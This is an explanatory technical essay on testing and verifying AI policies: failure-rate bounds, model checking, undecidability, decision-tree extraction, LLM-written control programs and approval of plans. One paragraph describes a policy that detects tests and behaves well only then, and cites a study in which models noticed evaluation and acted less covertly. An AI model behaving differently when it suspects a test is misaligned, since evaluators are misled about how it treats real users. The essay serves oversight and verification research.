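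Changes to training can matter as much as the choice between a network and a program. In an earlier experiment with a racing simulator, programs that had learned to drive on one track could also finish others, while neural networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove more slowly. They trained 30 networks on one of the tracks with the reward for speed halved. Thirteen learned to complete it, and of these, 76 percent also finished one unseen track and 69 percent finished another. In another set of tasks, networks given sparse observations like those available to the programs generalized from small grids to 100 × 100 grids in four tasks out of five.

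Rajabpour and colleagues' results weaken the case for choosing programs merely because a network failed outside its training examples. The researchers don't rule out an advantage for programs, and they recommend testing programs on tasks that require structures such as stacks, which are hard for networks to learn.

### What testing shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly

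p = 3/N.

If a system passes all N tests, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. With 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03 percent, which allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a system works properly unless it receives one particular six-digit code. Ten thousand tests with random codes have a 1 percent chance of including it. If users also enter random codes, the system will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses, well within the limit. But an attacker who knows the code can make it fail every time.

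A harmless difference between tests and use can have a similar effect. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that check whether a move in a text game is legal. They tested the program for each of 145 games on ten runs of 1,000 moves and found no illegal moves. If the 10,000 moves for one game had been independent, the limit on its rate of illegal moves would have been 0.03 percent. But when Gemini played the Fifteen Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, with the help of such a program, 3.4 percent of its moves were illegal, more than a hundred times that limit. This is probably because the program proposed the moves in the tests, while Gemini proposed them in actual play.

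A policy that reads observations can also respond to signs that it is being tested, with just one extra rule such as "if the customer's name is Test User, follow the manual". Tests then sample only the rows of the lookup table that contain the sign, while customers encounter the others. A programmer could write this rule, or the system could learn it from training in which tests and ordinary use looked different. The system needn't intend to deceive. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly against their instructions.

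More tests of the same kind don't help, because they sample the same rows. Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or check the policy's description instead of sampling its behaviour.

### Checking a controller against a model of the world

If an engineer has a finite-state controller and a model of its surroundings, a computer can calculate the probability that something goes wrong. It combines the two into a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities and has no choices left to make. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) gives a standard construction, in which each state of the chain is a pair (s, n) of a world state and a memory state. If the controller's action a depends only on n, and δ is the rule that updates its memory, the chain moves with probability

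P(s′, n′ | s, n) = P(s′ | s, a) · Σ P(o | s′, a),

where the sum covers every observation o for which δ(n, o) = n′.

The three-state controller of the robot that chops through a trunk makes a small example. Suppose the robot's sensor gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, independently at each check. The bad states are those in which the robot has stopped and the trunk is still standing. Let qₖ be the probability of reaching one when k units of wood remain and the robot is about to chop. With one unit left, the next chop fells the trunk, so q₁ = 0. Otherwise the robot chops and checks. It stops too soon with probability 0.1, and with probability 0.9 it chops again with one unit fewer:

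qₖ = 0.1 + 0.9 · qₖ₋₁.

This gives q₂ = 0.1 and q₃ = 0.19. For a trunk of ten units, the robot stops too soon 61 percent of the time.

An engineer could add one memory state, in which the robot checks again after a reading of "fallen" and stops only if the second reading agrees. Both readings are wrong with probability 0.01, so

qₖ = 0.01 + 0.99 · qₖ₋₁.

The probability of stopping too soon falls to about 2 percent for three units and 8.6 percent for ten. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) specifies a controller's requirements as a limit on the probability of reaching certain states. If the limit here is 5 percent, the new controller is acceptable for trunks of up to six units.

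These figures cover runs of every length, including those in which the robot keeps chopping at a trunk that has already fallen. In larger problems, a model checker writes one equation for each pair of states and solves them together. The result is exact only for the model. If a jammed sensor gives the same wrong answer twice in a row, checking again doesn't help, and the probability for three units rises back to 19 percent. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) assumes that designers specify actions only for observations their model predicts. If the sensor returns an error code that isn't in the model, the controller has no rule for it and the calculation leaves it out.

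### Checking a language model this way

The method also works for a policy whose description nobody understands, if only a few situations can arise. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start from the initial state of a simulated task, describe it to a language model in words, and read an action from the answer. They add every state this action could lead to, ask about each of those, and continue until no new states appear. In effect, they write out the lookup table for the situations the language model can reach. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of reaching a bad state.

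In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 × 4 squares with four holes. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. With four of the five small language models that Gross and colleagues tried, the agent had a 96 to 98 percent chance of falling into the water, compared with 18 percent for a network trained specifically for the task.

With the fifth model, a version of Mistral, the probability of falling into the water was zero, but the agent could reach only four squares, with ten possible moves between them. This fits a policy that always answers "up", which would keep the agent in the top row, where there are no holes. The agent could never reach the goal in the opposite corner, because the shortest route passes through seven squares. The policy satisfies the property "never fall into the water" but is useless, so a specification that excludes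 it must also require a minimum probability of reaching the goal.

The check covers the instructions given to the language model and the program that reads its answers, since changing either can change the actions. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, so each prompt always got the same answer, and considered only policies without memory. Even so, one small model took over four hours for 17 states because it wrote out its reasoning each time. If an agent also remembers its conversation, every possible conversation adds a memory state, and there are far too many to write out.

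### Why no method works for every program

A policy written as an ordinary program may have no limit on its memory. One might hope for a checker that reads any such program and determines whether it ever does something forbidden, such as typing a wrong key. A short argument shows that there can't be one:

1. Take any program Q, and write a policy that runs Q and then types a wrong key.
2. This policy types a wrong key if Q finishes, and does nothing if Q runs forever.
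3. The checker would therefore tell us whether Q ever finishes.
4. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a general result about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only what a program does, not how it is written. For example, it is easy to check whether a description has at most 100 states.

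The same paper concludes that evaluating alignment is undecidable for a general AI system that can run any program. This is correct for a method that has to judge every possible program, but it is still possible to prove some programs safe. For example, a one-line proof shows that a policy that always waits never types a wrong key. Developers can therefore choose to build a program they know how to check.

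Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that safety should come from a system's architecture, which should guarantee that the system always halts. This guarantee helps, but it isn't enough if the number of possible inputs is unlimited. For example, a policy could, at each step t, run a program Q for t steps and type a wrong key if Q has finished by then. The policy always responds within a limited time, but determining whether it ever types a wrong key requires determining whether Q finishes.

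Checking becomes possible if the language excludes policies that can run arbitrary programs. One way is to allow only controllers with a fixed number of memory states. A model checker can then examine every state such a controller might reach in a finite model of the world. However, some policies can't be written this way. For example, no finite controller can type codes of every length.

Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A checker could follow a program until the contents of its memory repeat. But even Russell and Subramanian's eight-megabyte computer has far too many possible memory contents for this to be practical.

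### Extracting a decision tree from a network

If a neural network plays well but is too complicated to check, a developer can train a simpler policy to imitate it and use that one instead. An influential method of this kind is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It produces a decision tree as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the network's action.
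2. Train a tree on these records. Give more weight to situations in which the worst action would cost a lot.
3. Let the tree play. For each situation it gets into, record what the network would have done there.
4. Add these records to the old ones, train a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because the tree makes mistakes and ends up in situations the network would have avoided. The weights keep the tree small by discounting choices that hardly matter. In the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes got a perfect score, while an older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

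Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. The tree got a perfect score over 50 games. By the formula for N tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

They then checked the tree itself. Each path through it applies in a region with straight boundaries, where the ball and paddle move in a simple way. They could therefore write the claim that the paddle never misses as a long formula of linear inequalities. They only had to check one round trip. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again, so the game never ends.

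A standard solver for such formulas found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by adding a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region, or by making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses from any of infinitely many starting positions.

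The proof applies only to the tree, so someone who wants the guarantee has to use the tree instead of the original network. The network didn't make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to tell whether it made others. The proof also required exact rules for how the ball moves, which they didn't have for the real Pong. For that game, they could check only a weaker property, that small changes in the input don't change the action.

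*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. For a simulated running robot, the tree in the 2018 paper had 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4 percent lower than the network. A computer can list the tests that led such a tree to an action, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through a deep tree.

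### Policies written as code

Language models can now write policies as ordinary programs, without a neural network to imitate. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 28 simulated robot tasks, such as packing objects or retrieving one from behind obstacles. They gave each coding agent a task description and a simulator to experiment with, but no ready-made planning methods. The agent had a budget of $20 to write one program that would work for any number and arrangement of objects. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new arrangements without help from a language model. They compared seven ways of writing programs, with five attempts per task, which produced 980 programs and 98,000 runs.

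For 16 of the tasks, they could also compare the programs with planners that experts had designed by hand. These planners work out a new plan for each arrangement:

| Method | Average success on the 16 tasks |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed planners | 47% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 82% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 95% |

On average, the agents' programs also needed about a tenth as much computation per arrangement as the planners. Some programs contained a small search that identified the obstacles in the way and then planned how to move them. Others adjusted one fixed sequence of movements to the objects' positions. The programs were least successful at sweeping or pouring many small objects, and in one sweeping task even Astra's programs solved only 3 percent of arrangements.

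Results on single tasks show how much the specification left open. In one task, Opus 5 wrote five programs from the same description, and they ranged from solving none of the 100 arrangements to solving all of them. In another, when Astra could read the simulator's source code, its average rose from 29 to 100 percent. A developer should therefore test each program separately rather than rely on the average for the model that wrote it. Even a program that solved all 100 arrangements could fail on up to 3 percent of others.

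Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete policies, as programs, for 16 one-player text games. The programs scored an average of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting. But GPT-5.2 at that setting did better in five games and worse in three, so the programs' higher average came from large margins in a few puzzles. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640. Lou and colleagues didn't try to write whole policies for two-player games, because such games often require searching through the opponent's possible replies during play.

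### Approving a plan with conditions

One advantage of code is that people can read it before using it. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to develop a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program landed successfully 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a neural network, although its average score was a third lower than the network's. Each score during the search came from ten attempts, and if these success rates did too, the program landed successfully only one more time than the network.

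Guo and colleagues print a shortened version with about a dozen rules. High up, the program fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 and otherwise corrects its tilt. In the middle range, it brakes at 0.5 and also corrects sideways drift. Near the ground, it brakes at 0.2 and steers towards the landing pad. A reviewer can understand each rule, change a threshold, and notice that tilt doesn't appear in the rules for flying near the ground.

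The reviewer can't follow every branch. If any of twelve rules might apply at each step, there are up to 12¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸, possible sequences of rules over a hundred steps. The missing rule for tilt matters only if the craft can reach the ground at an angle after all the earlier corrections. The reviewer can't determine that from the rules alone and needs tests or a proof that uses a model of the spacecraft. Guo and colleagues say that engineers can formally verify the program, but report only test results.

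Reading the code can also reveal assumptions that tests might miss. The program that Gemini wrote for Minesweeper first looks for squares that must be safe. If it finds none, it estimates the risk of each remaining square and picks the least risky one. According to a comment in the code, the program assumes ten mines, the usual number for an 8 × 8 board. Tests on 8 × 8 boards with ten mines would never reveal a problem, but a reviewer who reads the comment knows that some of the estimates will be wrong on a board with more mines.

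Approval means less when a rule doesn't name an action. Suppose a travel agent's AI system proposes this plan:

```
book the 9:00 train if it costs less than $80
otherwise, book the 11:00 train
if both are full, plan again
```

A reviewer can see from the first two lines exactly what the system may book. The third could lead to a flight, a hire car or a message to the customer, depending on the planner's output at that moment. A reviewer who approves the third line is approving a procedure for choosing actions, not any particular action. Ginsberg excluded such entries from his definition of universal plans for a similar reason.

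*Sapien* (2026), a system that controls which actions an AI agent may take, uses this kind of entry for permissions. Some parts of a set of permissions can be left blank until the agent reaches them. A short function then produces an instruction, and a language model writes the missing permissions from that instruction and the surrounding permissions. A second call to the model checks the draft for mistakes. Other permissions can depend on a language model's judgement of whether a condition holds, though Sapien instructs the model to use ordinary code for this wherever possible. A reader of the original permissions can't tell what either kind of entry will allow.

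A reviewer can still set limits on the planner's output. For example, the travel agent could require that any new plan cost at most $150 and use only trains, and have a separate program block any booking that breaks these rules. It could also require a person to approve the new plan before the system carries it out, which takes longer but lets that person see the actual bookings. Without such limits, what the reviewer has approved depends entirely on the planner. If the developer later replaces the language model, "plan again" may lead to different bookings even though the approved plan hasn't changed.
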